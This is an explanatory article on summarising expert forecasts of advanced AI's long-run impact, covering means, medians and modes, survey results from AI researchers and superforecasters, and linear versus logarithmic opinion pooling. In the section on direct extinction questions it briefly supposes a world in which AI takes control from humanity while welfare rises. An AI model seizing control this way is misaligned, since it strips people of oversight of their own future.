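# Forming a central estimate when experts' forecasts range from utopia to catastrophe

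## What does a central estimate mean when the outcome may be utopia or catastrophe?

A central estimate is a single figure, usually a mean, median or mode, that represents a range of possible values. Economists publish central estimates of next year's inflation, and weather services publish them for tomorrow's temperature. One figure works fairly well for these quantities because the likely values cluster around it. A forecaster who expects inflation of 2% normally thinks 1.9% and 2.1% are quite likely too, so someone who hears only "2%" misses little.

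The long-run effect of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a harder case. Some of the people who study it expect great flourishing, others expect human extinction or something close to it, and some consider both a real possibility. Their forecasts can always be averaged, but whether the average describes a future anybody should expect depends on what one averages and how one interprets the result.

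### Scenarios, credences and odds

The IPCC's *Glossary S*, a list of terms from the UN's climate panel, defines a scenario as a plausible description of how the future may develop, and adds that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". A scenario by itself carries no probability. A list of scenarios becomes a forecast when somebody divides 100% of probability among them, which requires the scenarios to be mutually exclusive and to cover every possibility.

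Scenarios presented without probabilities can make people's forecasts more extreme. *Forecasting* (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, 2020), a long review of the field, describes two experiments in which Goodwin and colleagues showed people an optimistic scenario followed by a pessimistic one, or the reverse. Seeing the opposing scenario moved forecasts further towards the extremes and made people more confident in their initial predictions. It is unclear how far this finding applies to forecasts about the fate of civilisation, but it is a reason to ask for probabilities as well as narratives.

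A person's credence in a claim is the probability they assign to it, given what they know. Odds express a probability p as the ratio p/(1 − p), so a credence of 60% is odds of 3 to 2, and a credence of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. The two credences differ by 59 percentage points, and their odds differ by a factor of about 150. If the possible values have an order, such as from worst to best, a forecast also has percentiles. The 10th percentile is the value with 10% of the probability at or below it, and the 50th percentile is the median.

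### An invented optimist and pessimist

The scale in this example comes from a real survey, reported in AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023). Researchers who publish in machine learning were asked to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (roughly, machines that outdo human workers at every task) will exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity. These ranged from "extremely good", with fast-growing human flourishing as an example, to "extremely bad", with extinction as an example.

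The two people in the table are fictitious, and so are their numbers. The scores simply number the outcomes from +2 down to −2.

| Outcome | Score | Optimist | Pessimist | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | +2 | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| On balance good | +1 | 25% | 4% | 14.5% |
| More or less neutral | 0 | 12% | 6% | 9% |
| On balance bad | −1 | 2% | 20% | 11% |
| Extremely bad | −2 | 1% | 60% | 30.5% |

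The last column is the average of the two probabilities for each outcome. Other rules for pooling forecasts would give different figures. The result is bimodal, with high probability at each end and the lowest at "neutral". These two people are further apart than the survey's respondents were as a group. AI Impacts reports that the average answers in 2022 were 24, 26, 18, 17 and 14% from best to worst, with no trough in the middle.

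### Which single figure?

Someone who trusts the two forecasters equally might adopt the averaged column as her own credences. If a journalist then asks her for one prediction, she has at least three respectable answers.

Her mean, the sum of each score times its probability, is (2 × 0.35) + (1 × 0.145) + (0 × 0.09) − (1 × 0.11) − (2 × 0.305) = 0.125, slightly above neutral. Her median is the outcome at which the running total of probability, counted from the worst outcome, first reaches 50%. The total rises from 30.5% to 41.5% to 50.5%, so her median is "neutral". Her mode, the outcome with the highest probability, is "extremely good". She could therefore tell the journalist that the future looks very slightly positive, neutral or extremely good, and each answer would describe the same beliefs.

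Each of these answers minimises a different kind of error. The mean minimises expected squared error. For any guess x, this error equals the variance of the forecast plus (x − mean)², and only the second term depends on the guess. The median minimises expected absolute error. Raising the guess moves it closer to every outcome above it and further from every outcome below it, so the expected error falls as long as more than half of the probability lies above the guess. The mode minimises the chance of being wrong, which is 1 minus the probability of the outcome guessed.

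This property of the mode holds for separate outcomes like the five here, but not for a continuous quantity such as temperature, where any exact guess is almost certain to be wrong. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, prove that no scoring function makes the mode the best report for every continuous distribution, even when only smooth distributions with one peak are considered.

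Here is what each possible guess would cost the holder of the averaged forecast, in expectation:

| Guess | Squared error | Absolute error | Chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 6.375 | 1.875 | 65% |
| On balance good | 3.625 | 1.575 | 85.5% |
| Neutral | 2.875 | 1.565 | 91% |
| On balance bad | 4.125 | 1.735 | 89% |
| Extremely bad | 7.375 | 2.125 | 69.5% |

Of the five guesses, "neutral" has the lowest average squared error and the lowest average absolute error, but it is also the least likely to be right. Its average error is low because a guess in the middle is never more than two steps from the truth. Someone who takes "neutral" as a description of what will probably happen has misread a guess that limits the size of the error.

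The median and the mode are also sensitive to small changes in a forecast of this shape. Moving one percentage point from "extremely bad" to "extremely good" changes the median to "on balance good". Moving 2.5 points from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" in the original figures changes the mode from the best outcome on the list to the worst, but lowers the mean only from 0.125 to 0.025.

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows that a well-informed forecaster can score worse than uninformed ones when nobody specifies which figure they want. In his simulation, three forecasters predict a volatile asset price. The optimist always predicts 5, the pessimist always predicts 0.05, and the statistician, who knows the process behind the price, predicts its true mean each day. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician has the lowest squared error, but the pessimist has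 a slightly lower absolute error than the statistician (0.96 against 0.97), and the optimist has the lowest relative error. If a forecaster with the statistician's knowledge learns the measure in advance and tailors the forecast to it, the uninformed forecasters no longer win. Gneiting concludes that whoever asks for a single figure must name either the error measure or the figure wanted. He also thinks that forecasts ought to be probability distributions, and that people still use single figures for reasons such as reporting requirements and tradition.

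If a full distribution is too much to report, a set of outcomes can describe the forecast better than a single point. The smallest set that holds more than 60% of the averaged forecast contains two of the five outcomes, "extremely good" and "extremely bad", which together hold 65.5%. Statisticians call such a set a highest density region, and Petropoulos and colleagues suggest it for forecasts with several peaks, for instance in scenario planning. They also warn that such regions are hard to score after the event, which they see as a reason to emphasize full distributions more.

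### A middling probability is not a middling outcome

The averaged forecast assigns a 30.5% probability to catastrophe, which is a middling probability of an extreme outcome. It assigns only 9% to a middling outcome, a future that is "more or less neutral". A middling probability is easy to confuse with a middling outcome because both sit somewhere in the middle of a scale, but the first scale measures how likely an outcome is and the second measures how good it is.

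People make this mistake with everyday forecasts too. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in five cities what that phrase means. Meteorologists mean that some rain will fall on 30% of days like tomorrow. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose that answer, but only between a fifth and a third of people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan did. The most common answer in the European cities was that it will rain for 30% of the time, which treats some rain as certain. Several people in New York and Berlin, answering in their own words, said it meant that "3 out of 10 meteorologists believe it will rain".

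Readers can misread a 30.5% chance of catastrophe in the same two ways. They can take it to mean a future that is about 30% catastrophic, and so mediocre but survivable. Or they can take it to mean that 30.5% of experts expect catastrophe, when in the example one of the two does. The rain survey dates from 2002 and did not cover AI forecasts, and people may make the first mistake more readily about rain than about extinction, since rain can fall for part of a day. Still, exposure to probabilities seems to correct such mistakes only slowly. Gigerenzer and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.2) between the share of a person's life spent with probabilistic forecasts and choosing the right answer.

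Their remedy is to state the class of events that a probability refers to. A one-off event like the arrival of advanced AI has no such class, because there are no similar events to count. The 30.5% is still meaningful. The person who holds it can use it to decide which bets to accept, check it for consistency with her other credences, and submit it to a proper scoring rule, a measure of accuracy on which forecasters expect to do best by reporting their true credence. One outcome will not show whether 30.5% was the right number, but over many questions a good forecaster's 30% claims should come true about 30% of the time. By contrast, "Expect a neutral future" is a bad prediction drawn from the same numbers, which imply a ten-in-eleven chance that it is wrong.

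### Peaks within a person and peaks across a panel

So far "the forecast" has meant one distribution over outcomes. A panel of experts also gives a spread of probabilities for a single outcome, such as each expert's probability of "extremely bad". Journalists often reduce either of these to one number without saying which one it summarizes.

Experts can agree with each other even when each of their forecasts has two peaks. Suppose ten experts all assign probabilities of 45, 4, 2, 4 and 45% to five outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. Each thinks the future will probably be either superb or dreadful, but they all give the same 45% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

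Experts can also disagree sharply about the risk of catastrophe while their average forecast has a single peak. Suppose half of a panel assigns probabilities of 10, 60, 25, 4 and 1% to the five outcomes, from best to worst, and the other half assigns 10, 45, 20, 15 and 10%. Their figures for "extremely bad" form two clusters, at 1% and 10%. But every member thinks "on balance good" is the most likely outcome, and the average forecast has its only peak there. So even if experts fall into two camps on the risk of catastrophe, that does not establish that the future is likely to be extreme.

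The median and the mean of the same forecasts can be far apart. In the 2022 survey, the median respondent gave an "extremely bad" outcome a 5% chance, while the mean was 14%. The mean was nearly three times as high because a minority gave very large figures (9% of respondents put the chance at 50% or more). The median is the chance given by the respondent in the middle, and AI Impacts warns against reading it as "5% of researchers expect an extremely bad outcome". Nearly half of the respondents gave that outcome a chance of 10% or more.

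Economists can measure how much of a pooled forecast's width comes from disagreement. Vansteenberghe (2024), in *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts*, traces the method to Zarnowitz and Lambros (1987), who separated forecasters' average individual uncertainty from their disagreement about the central forecast. When distributions are simply averaged, the variance of the result is exactly the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means. On the scores above, the optimist's mean is 1.41 and the pessimist's is −1.16. Their averaged forecast has a variance of 2.86, of which 1.21 is the average of their own variances and 1.65 comes from the gap between their means, so disagreement accounts for more than half of the variance. The averaged column alone doesn't show this split, because two people who both held exactly those averaged credences would produce the same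 column without disagreeing.

### The scores are arbitrary

The mean of 0.125 assumes, without evidence, that extinction is as bad as flourishing is good and that the outcomes are equally spaced. Inflation forecasts have a milder form of this problem. In the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, respondents assign probabilities to ranges of inflation, and analysts compute a mean from the midpoint of each range. The top range has no upper limit, so the analyst must choose one. Vansteenberghe uses 10.62%, the highest euro-area inflation in his sample. He cautions that the resulting measure of uncertainty gives only an order of magnitude for 2022 and 2023, when forecasters put a lot of probability in the top range.

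The AI scale has no units, both of its end categories are open, and no historical record can set their limits. Scoring extinction at −10 instead of −2, with the other scores unchanged, lowers the mean of the averaged forecast from 0.125 to about −2.3. The mean turns negative once extinction scores below about −2.4. The median and modal outcomes don't change, because rescoring the outcomes without reordering them leaves their probabilities the same. A mean outcome for the future of AI therefore combines a forecast with a value judgement, and anyone who reports one ought to state that judgement.

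Researchers also disagree about whether likely futures sit at two ends of a scale of value. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* examines the thesis that they are either extremely good or comparatively worthless. One possible defence is that any society that survives will very likely converge on a near-best form. MacAskill and Assadi reject the thesis in *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the same work, arguing that values, institutions and distributions of power could lock in during the coming century, and that people can influence which ones do. If so, surviving futures may differ greatly in worth, and a single score of +2 for everything "extremely good" would hide some of the differences that matter most.

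## How far apart are the experts on AI, and do they form two camps?

The invented optimist and pessimist in the earlier example disagreed about nearly everything. Some real AI researchers are that far apart, but most are not. Many researchers who expect advanced AI to go well also see a serious chance of catastrophe.

### The five-outcome question

Müller and Bostrom used the scale from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" in 2012 and 2013, and the experts they polled put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three. AI Impacts later adopted the scale for its 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences.

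*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 wave of the survey. Of its 2,778 participants, 2,704 answered the five-outcome question. Their median probability for "extremely bad" was 5%, and their mean was 9%, down from 14% in 2022, when only 559 people answered. The median for "extremely good" was 10% in both years, down from 20% in 2016.

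In the 2023 survey, about 68% of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these net optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, while 59% of the net pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Of all respondents, 64% put some probability on both extremes.

These percentages imply that more than half of the researchers who see at least a 5% chance of the worst outcome still expect AI to turn out well on balance. Net optimists who gave that outcome 5% or more make up about 33% of all respondents (48% of 68%), while everyone who gave it 5% or more makes up 58%. The worried and hopeful researchers therefore overlap, although 5% is a low threshold for worry, and an optimist who gives the worst outcome a 5% chance is still far from a pessimist who gives it 60%.

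Medians from this kind of question can't be read together as one forecast, because they may not sum to 100%. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 AI researchers on the same scale in 2019. Grace and colleagues give the medians as 20, 27, 16, 10 and 2% from best outcome to worst, a total of 75%. Each median is the middle answer for one outcome and may have come from a different person, so no respondent may have held all five beliefs. Means sum to 100% if every respondent's answers do.

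### Asking about extinction directly

AI Impacts also asks each respondent one of several questions that explicitly name the worst outcome. The most general version asks how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered it in 2023 again gave a median of 5%, but their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which used the same question in a study of an audience at Harvard.

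The mean for the direct question is therefore almost twice as high as for "extremely bad" on the five-outcome scale, although the researchers come from the same pool. If anything, one would expect the direct question to get lower answers, because only the five-outcome question is conditional on machines one day outdoing humans at every task.

One possible explanation is that the two questions cover different futures. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a world in which AI takes control from humanity while human welfare rises rapidly. Many people who care mainly about the long-term future would call that an existential catastrophe. A respondent who thinks first of welfare might rate it "on balance good" but still count it as disempowerment when asked about that specifically.

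The other explanation is that people give an outcome a higher probability when a question singles it out. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* similarly criticises the way the survey frames the question. AI Impacts' own data provides some support for this explanation. A second version of the question asks about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI. That is one way for AI advances to cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more probable than the general case. Yet 51% of the people who saw the narrower question gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 47% of those who saw the general one and 41% of those who saw a third version. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, and the differences are modest. Still, they are large enough to make small movements in the headline figure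 hard to interpret.

The general public seems to be far more sensitive to wording. In polling connected with a 2022 forecasting tournament, the public's median estimate of the risk fell from 5% to about 1 in 15 million when the pollsters changed how they asked, a much larger shift than any in the AI Impacts data.

The latest wave dates from December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio, a Hungarian business site, reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people, 2,052 of them (10%) responded, and 1,580 remained after it removed those invited by mistake. On the general question the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Richard Hanania, a commentator, gives the quartiles as 1, 10 and 25%.

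The median answer to this question doubled in 14 months, from 5% to 10%, but the rest of the data suggests that researchers' worry grew by less than that. The mean rose by only two points. Across all three versions of the question, the share of respondents who gave at least 10% was about 47% in 2023 and 51% in 2024. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a shift of a few respondents in every hundred can push that share past half and move the median straight from 5% to 10%.

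### Superforecasters, safety leaders and a Harvard audience

Much larger gaps appear between groups that organisers recruited in different ways. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together experts on several catastrophic risks and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-range forecasting questions. Grace and colleagues list the median probabilities that AI will drive humanity extinct by 2100, with 95% intervals for each median:

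| Group | Median | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10 to 0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49 to 10% |
| Nuclear and biorisk experts | 2% | 1.00 to 4.03% |
| General existential-risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9 to 14% |

There were few AI experts, so their interval is very wide, and its lower end overlaps with the superforecasters' interval. There were only 15 general existential-risk experts. The tournament is therefore good evidence that superforecasters as a group were less worried, but rather poor evidence about the typical AI expert.

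Participants spent months exchanging arguments, and the organisers paid for persuasion. Few changed their minds, and the superforecasters and the experts finished about as far apart as they had begun. This suggests that such disagreements don't simply come from one side not having heard the other's case, but it doesn't show which side was right.

The size of the gap depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. For extinction by 2030, the superforecasters' median was 0.0001% and the domain experts' was 0.02%, which is 200 times higher but a difference of only about 0.02 percentage points. For extinction by 2100, the ratio is smaller, at about 8, but the difference is larger, at 2.6 percentage points.

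At the other end are people whose work or interests revolve around AI risk. A survey of AI safety leaders in February 2026 found a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The Harvard audience, who had come to a public event on existential risk from AI, gave a higher mean of 50.5% before it began, and their median fell in the band from 40 to 60%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference from the 2023 researchers partly to self-selection. It also lists changes to the wording, the use of answer bands instead of free numbers, and two or more years of AI progress between the surveys. Because the surveys differed in all these ways at once, we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

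Here are the main results side by side:

| Group and date | What the figure covers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | – |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | – |
| AI researchers, 2022 | "Extremely bad" on the five-outcome scale | 5% | 14% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | "Extremely bad" on the five-outcome scale | 5% | 9% |
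| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 10% | 18.3% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | AI catastrophe | 25% | 34% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 40–60% | 50.5% |

The rows don't all measure the same thing. In the tournament, "extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive, so a large but powerless human population wouldn't count. Someone could, without contradiction, answer 2% to the tournament's question and 15% to AI Impacts' question. Part of the gap between the top and bottom of the table therefore comes from differences in the questions, but the available figures don't show how much.

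The word "catastrophe" causes even more confusion. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it can mean a million deaths or a financial loss of 100 billion dollars. The paper collected judgements from 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. With business as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. With pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10%. These results sound much more alarming than anything in the table, but civilisation could survive several catastrophes of that size.

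### Why the mean is higher than the median

In most of these surveys the mean is well above the median, because probabilities can't go below zero. If the median is 5%, an answer can be at most five points below it but up to 95 points above it.

In the December 2024 survey, the highest quarter of the answers accounts for more than half of the mean. A quarter of the respondents gave 1% or less, a quarter between 1 and 10%, a quarter between 10 and 25%, and a quarter 25% or more. The lower three quarters can add at most 0.25 × (1 + 10 + 25) = 9 points to the mean of 18.3%, so the top quarter must add at least 9.3 points. Its answers must therefore average at least 37%. The same calculation, using the lowest answers the quartiles allow for the other three quarters, shows that the top quarter's average is at most about 62%.

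The 18.3% figure depends mainly on the quarter of respondents who gave the highest answers, while the 10% figure would stay the same if all of them had answered 99%.

The safety leaders show the same pattern more weakly, with a mean about 1.4 times their median, compared with 1.8 times for the researchers. The Harvard audience shows no visible gap between mean and median. Its typical answer is near 50%, which leaves as much room for lower answers as for higher ones.

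A large gap between the mean and median can arise even when experts don't form two camps, a calm majority and an alarmed minority. Suppose that experts' answers run from 0.1% to 100% and are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the probability by ten. A third of the answers then fall between 0.1% and 1%, a third between 1% and 10%, and a third between 10% and 100%. The median is the square root of 0.1 × 100, about 3.2%, and the mean is (100 − 0.1) / ln(1000), about 14.5%. The mean is more than four times the median, even though the answers don't cluster.

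### One long spread or two camps?

If experts formed two camps, a chart of their answers would have two humps with a dip between them. The December 2024 quartiles show that half of the respondents gave answers between 1 and 25%. This rules out the most extreme split, with one camp near zero, the other at 50% or above, and hardly anyone in between.

The same quartiles allow a rough test of the distribution's shape. Each range in this table holds about a quarter of the answers, so the answers are denser in the narrower ranges. On the logarithmic scale, a range's width is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of its top to its bottom. The range from 10 to 25% is therefore log(2.5) wide, or about 0.4 of a tenfold step.

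| Range of answers | Share of respondents per percentage point | Share per tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1% | 25% | depends on the cut-off |
| 1 to 10% | 2.8% | 25% |
| 10 to 25% | 1.7% | 63% |
| 25 to 100% | 0.3% | 42% |

On the ordinary scale, the density falls all the way from left to right, with one pile of answers near zero and a long thin tail. On the logarithmic scale, the densest region shown is between 10 and 25%, and the long tail points left, towards the tiny probabilities. Both charts have one peak, but high estimates look like outliers on the first, while people who think the risk is negligible look unusual on the second.

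This test is crude because four ranges can't reveal a small second cluster, such as a group of people at 50% inside the top quarter. Finer ranges would have a different problem. Answers tend to pile up at round numbers such as 1, 5, 10 and 50%, so a cluster at 50% may reflect rounding more than a school of thought. A proper test would need every individual answer and would have to allow for rounding.

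Hanania looked at a chart of experts' estimates from 2022 and judged them roughly evenly spread between 0.1% and 100% on a logarithmic scale. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. That may be too strong, since many researchers put some weight on both extremes, but two camps would not produce an even spread.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) also uses a logarithmic scale, plotting the 1,321 researchers' answers from 2023 beside those of 241 AI language models to the same question. Counting the models as 241 additional experts would be a mistake, however closely they cluster, because developers train them on much the same body of human writing, which includes plenty of discussion of this question.

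A logarithmic scale has weaknesses too. It can't show an answer of 0%, and on the five-outcome question, 36% of the 2023 respondents gave zero to at least one of the two extremes. The chart must either drop these zeros or move them to some small number, and moving them can create an artificial hump at the left edge. The scale also squeezes high probabilities together. Going from 50% to 99% appears as roughly a doubling, although the odds rise from 1 to 1 to 99 to 1.

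Odds treat both ends of the probability scale alike, and they are a good measure of how much evidence separates two people, because a piece of evidence multiplies a person's odds. Moving from 1% to 10% multiplies the odds by 11, while moving from 10% to 25% only triples them. Measured in odds, the researcher at the lower quartile in 2024 was further from the median than the researcher at the upper quartile, but in percentage points the upper quartile was further away.

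The choice between percentage points and odds can change which topics look most contentious. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), also a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, regularly asks a standing group of experts for forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a LEAP question on whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a famous set of mathematical problems, by 2040. The upper quartile was 81% and the lower quartile 30%, a gap of 51 percentage points. That is about twice the gap for extinction or disempowerment in the 2024 survey. In odds, however, the upper quartile is 10 times the lower for the mathematical question and 33 times the lower for extinction or disempowerment.

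Some individual respondents split nearly all their probability between the best and worst outcomes. Grace and colleagues drew 800 of the 2023 answers as thin vertical bars, one per person, with colours for the five outcomes. *Quick polls on AGI doom* points out that a few of the bars contain almost nothing except extinction and bliss, and calls them "MIRI flashlights", after a research institute known for its pessimism about AI. A person with 51% on bliss and 49% on extinction counts as a net optimist, and one with the figures reversed counts as a net pessimist, so the two would fall in opposite camps even though their forecasts are nearly the same.

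The way researchers report a survey can also produce two camps. When Michael and colleagues surveyed 327 computational linguists in 2022, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed that decisions by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war this century. Each percentage combines weak answers with firm ones, which always leaves two groups, even if most people are near the middle. Reporting each option separately can show where people stand within each group. In a 2023 poll of 216 computer science professors, also in the list that Grace and colleagues compiled, 20% were extremely optimistic about where AI will end up, 52% somewhat optimistic, 15% somewhat pessimistic and 2% extremely pessimistic. These answers have a single peak, on the optimistic side of the middle.

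The idea of two camps probably comes largely from comparing groups like those in the first half of the big table with those in the second. A logarithmic chart combining the superforecasters' and safety leaders' estimates would very likely show two humps, since their medians differ by a factor of about 65. The humps would reflect a real difference, but only between two groups that somebody chose to compare. Among AI researchers in general, the evidence favours one long, skewed spread.

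### When a share of people passes for a probability

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers about the long-run effect of AI on humanity. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, 48.5% expected a very good or fairly good effect, 19.4% a somewhat negative one and 9.7% an extremely negative one. The 9.7% is a share of researchers, and it is only by coincidence close to 9%, the average probability that researchers in 2023 gave to an extremely bad outcome. If every researcher gave an extremely bad outcome a 9% chance and thought a good one likely, none would choose the worst category in the Cybernews poll.

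LEAP had a subtler form of the same problem. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the project as an attempt to map the full range of views on AI among experts and the public. In one question, LEAP presented scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. It asked respondents what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was. The institute first reported the answers as the probabilities that experts gave to the scenarios.

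Asking in this roundabout way makes it possible to score the forecasts eventually. The scenarios are prose descriptions, and no instrument can measure which of them has come true, but the panel's votes can be counted.

But as critics of the report objected, a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a probability q. She thinks that if it happens, a share a of the panel will recognise it as rapid, and that if it doesn't happen, a share b will choose "rapid" anyway. The share she should predict is

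q × a + (1 − q) × b.

This equals q for every value of q only if a is 100% and b is 0%, that is, if she expects the panel to be unanimous and right whatever happens. Real panels argue about what has happened as well as about what will happen. The table shows what a predicted share of 25% could mean:

| Votes for "rapid" if progress is rapid | Votes for "rapid" if it is not | Probability behind a predicted share of 25% |
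|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 25% |
| 90% | 5% | 24% |
| 60% | 20% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 0% |
| 60% | 0% | 42% |

If nearly everyone on the panel votes the same way, reading the answers as probabilities does little harm. If the panel is likely to split, the same answer can come from someone who rules out rapid progress or from someone who gives it almost an even chance. An expert could also be almost certain of moderate progress and still predict a vote of 25, 50 and 25% across the three scenarios, because she expects her colleagues to disagree about what they have lived through. Reading her answers as probabilities would make her look very unsure about the future, when she only doubts that the panel will agree.

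The institute corrected its wording to say that experts expect a certain share of panelists to choose each scenario. This is accurate but less useful to someone who wants a probability, because calculating one would require each expert's values for a and b. LEAP asks for probabilities directly in its other questions, such as the one about a Millennium Prize Problem.

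## How can several experts' probabilities be combined into one?

Even when every expert states a probability, someone has to choose a rule for combining them. The choice hardly matters if the experts roughly agree. But the invented optimist and pessimist put the probability of catastrophe at 1% and 60%, and one of the two best-known rules combines these into 30.5%, while the other gives 13.6%.

### Four rules and one very low forecast

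The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic mean of the experts' probabilities. For an event A and n experts,

P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A),

where P₁(A) is the first expert's probability and w₁ is that expert's weight. The weights can't be negative and must sum to 1. They are equal in all the examples below, since choosing better ones is a separate problem. The "simple average" column in the earlier example was a linear pool.

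The logarithmic pool uses the weighted geometric mean instead. For each outcome x on a list of exclusive outcomes,

P(x) = c × P₁(x)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(x)^wₙ,

where c is whatever number makes the results sum to 1. If the list has only two outcomes, "it happens" and "it doesn't", this is the same as taking the geometric mean of the experts' odds, or averaging the logarithms of their odds.

Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, explains that log-odds are a natural scale for combining probabilities because evidence multiplies a person's odds and so adds to their log-odds. If all the experts began with the same prior (their probability before seeing any evidence), averaging their log-odds gives the probability that someone with that prior would reach after seeing evidence of the experts' average strength.

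Median pooling takes the middle probability. With only two experts, it gives the same result as the linear pool. The medians may not sum to 100% when there are more than two outcomes.

Extremizing comes after pooling. In its simplest form, it raises the pooled odds to a power d greater than 1, which moves the probability away from 50%.

The table shows each rule's result when four experts give an event a 10% chance and a fifth gives it a much lower one. The last row uses d = 1.5.

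| Rule | Fifth expert: 0.1% | Fifth expert: 0.0001% | Fifth expert: 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 8.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Logarithmic pool | 4.2% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Logarithmic pool, extremized | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0% |

The fifth expert's forecast has no effect on the median. The linear pool reflects the fact that one expert in five disagrees, but it hardly changes with how strongly that expert disagrees. In the logarithmic pool, each further tenfold drop in the fifth forecast divides the pooled odds by about 1.6, without limit. If the fifth expert answers zero, the pooled probability is zero whatever the other four say.

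This veto is a problem for AI surveys. Many respondents in 2023 gave a zero to one of the extremes, so a logarithmic pool of their raw answers would give at least one extreme a probability of zero. If every outcome received a zero from somebody, the rule would give no answer at all. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) avoids this by applying the rule only to people who give every outcome some probability. Replacing the zeros with a small number would also avoid it, but the result would then depend on the number chosen.

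### Pooling the optimist and the pessimist

Here are both pools for the five outcomes:

| Outcome | Optimist | Pessimist | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 60% | 10% | 35% | 42.9% |
| On balance good | 25% | 4% | 14.5% | 17.5% |
| More or less neutral | 12% | 6% | 9% | 14.9% |
| On balance bad | 2% | 20% | 11% | 11.1% |
| Extremely bad | 1% | 60% | 30.5% | 13.6% |

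For "extremely bad", the geometric mean is √(0.01 × 0.60) ≈ 0.077. The five geometric means sum to 0.571, and dividing by that sum gives a combined probability of 13.6%.

The logarithmic pool favours the optimist because the optimist gives the worst outcome only 1%, while the pessimist gives the best outcome 10%. Suppose the pessimist lowered that 10% to 1% and moved the other nine points to "on balance bad". The pooled probabilities, from best to worst, would then be 18.6, 24.0, 20.4, 18.3 and 18.6%, making "on balance good" the most likely outcome. The two extremes together would get only 37%, although each forecaster would give them 61%, so the pool can make a moderate outcome more likely than an extreme one even when both forecasters expect an extreme.

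Neyman gives an example where this behaviour is right. A monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, another looks under the second, and neither sees anything. Each then divides nearly all their probability between the two beds they haven't checked. The linear pool gives the third bed about 50%. The logarithmic pool gives it 94.6%, which is much more sensible because together the experts have ruled out the other two.

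The example works because each low probability is based on an observation. An AI optimist who gives extinction a 1% chance has made no comparable observation. The optimist may have good arguments, but the pessimist has usually heard them and remains unconvinced.

### Merging and splitting outcomes

Suppose someone only wants to know whether there will be a catastrophe, and merges the four better outcomes into one before pooling. The optimist then gives catastrophe 1% and the merged outcome 99%, while the pessimist gives them 60% and 40%. The logarithmically pooled probability of catastrophe falls from 13.6% to 11.0%, although neither expert's own probability of catastrophe has changed.

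This happens because, in a logarithmic pool, disagreement about any outcome on the list lowers the sum of the geometric means. If "no catastrophe" is treated as one outcome, the optimist's 99% and the pessimist's 40% have a geometric mean of 0.629. If it is split into four outcomes, their geometric means add up to only 0.493, because the optimist and pessimist also disagree about which of the four is likely. Catastrophe has a geometric mean of 0.077 in both cases, so its share of the total is larger when the other outcomes are split.

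Splitting catastrophe has the opposite effect. Suppose the optimist's 1% consists of 0.9% for extinction and 0.1% for permanent disempowerment, while the pessimist's 60% consists of 10% for extinction and 50% for disempowerment. If the other four outcomes stay separate, the pooled chance of either catastrophe falls to 9.6%. The split would have made no difference if both people had divided catastrophe in the same proportions.

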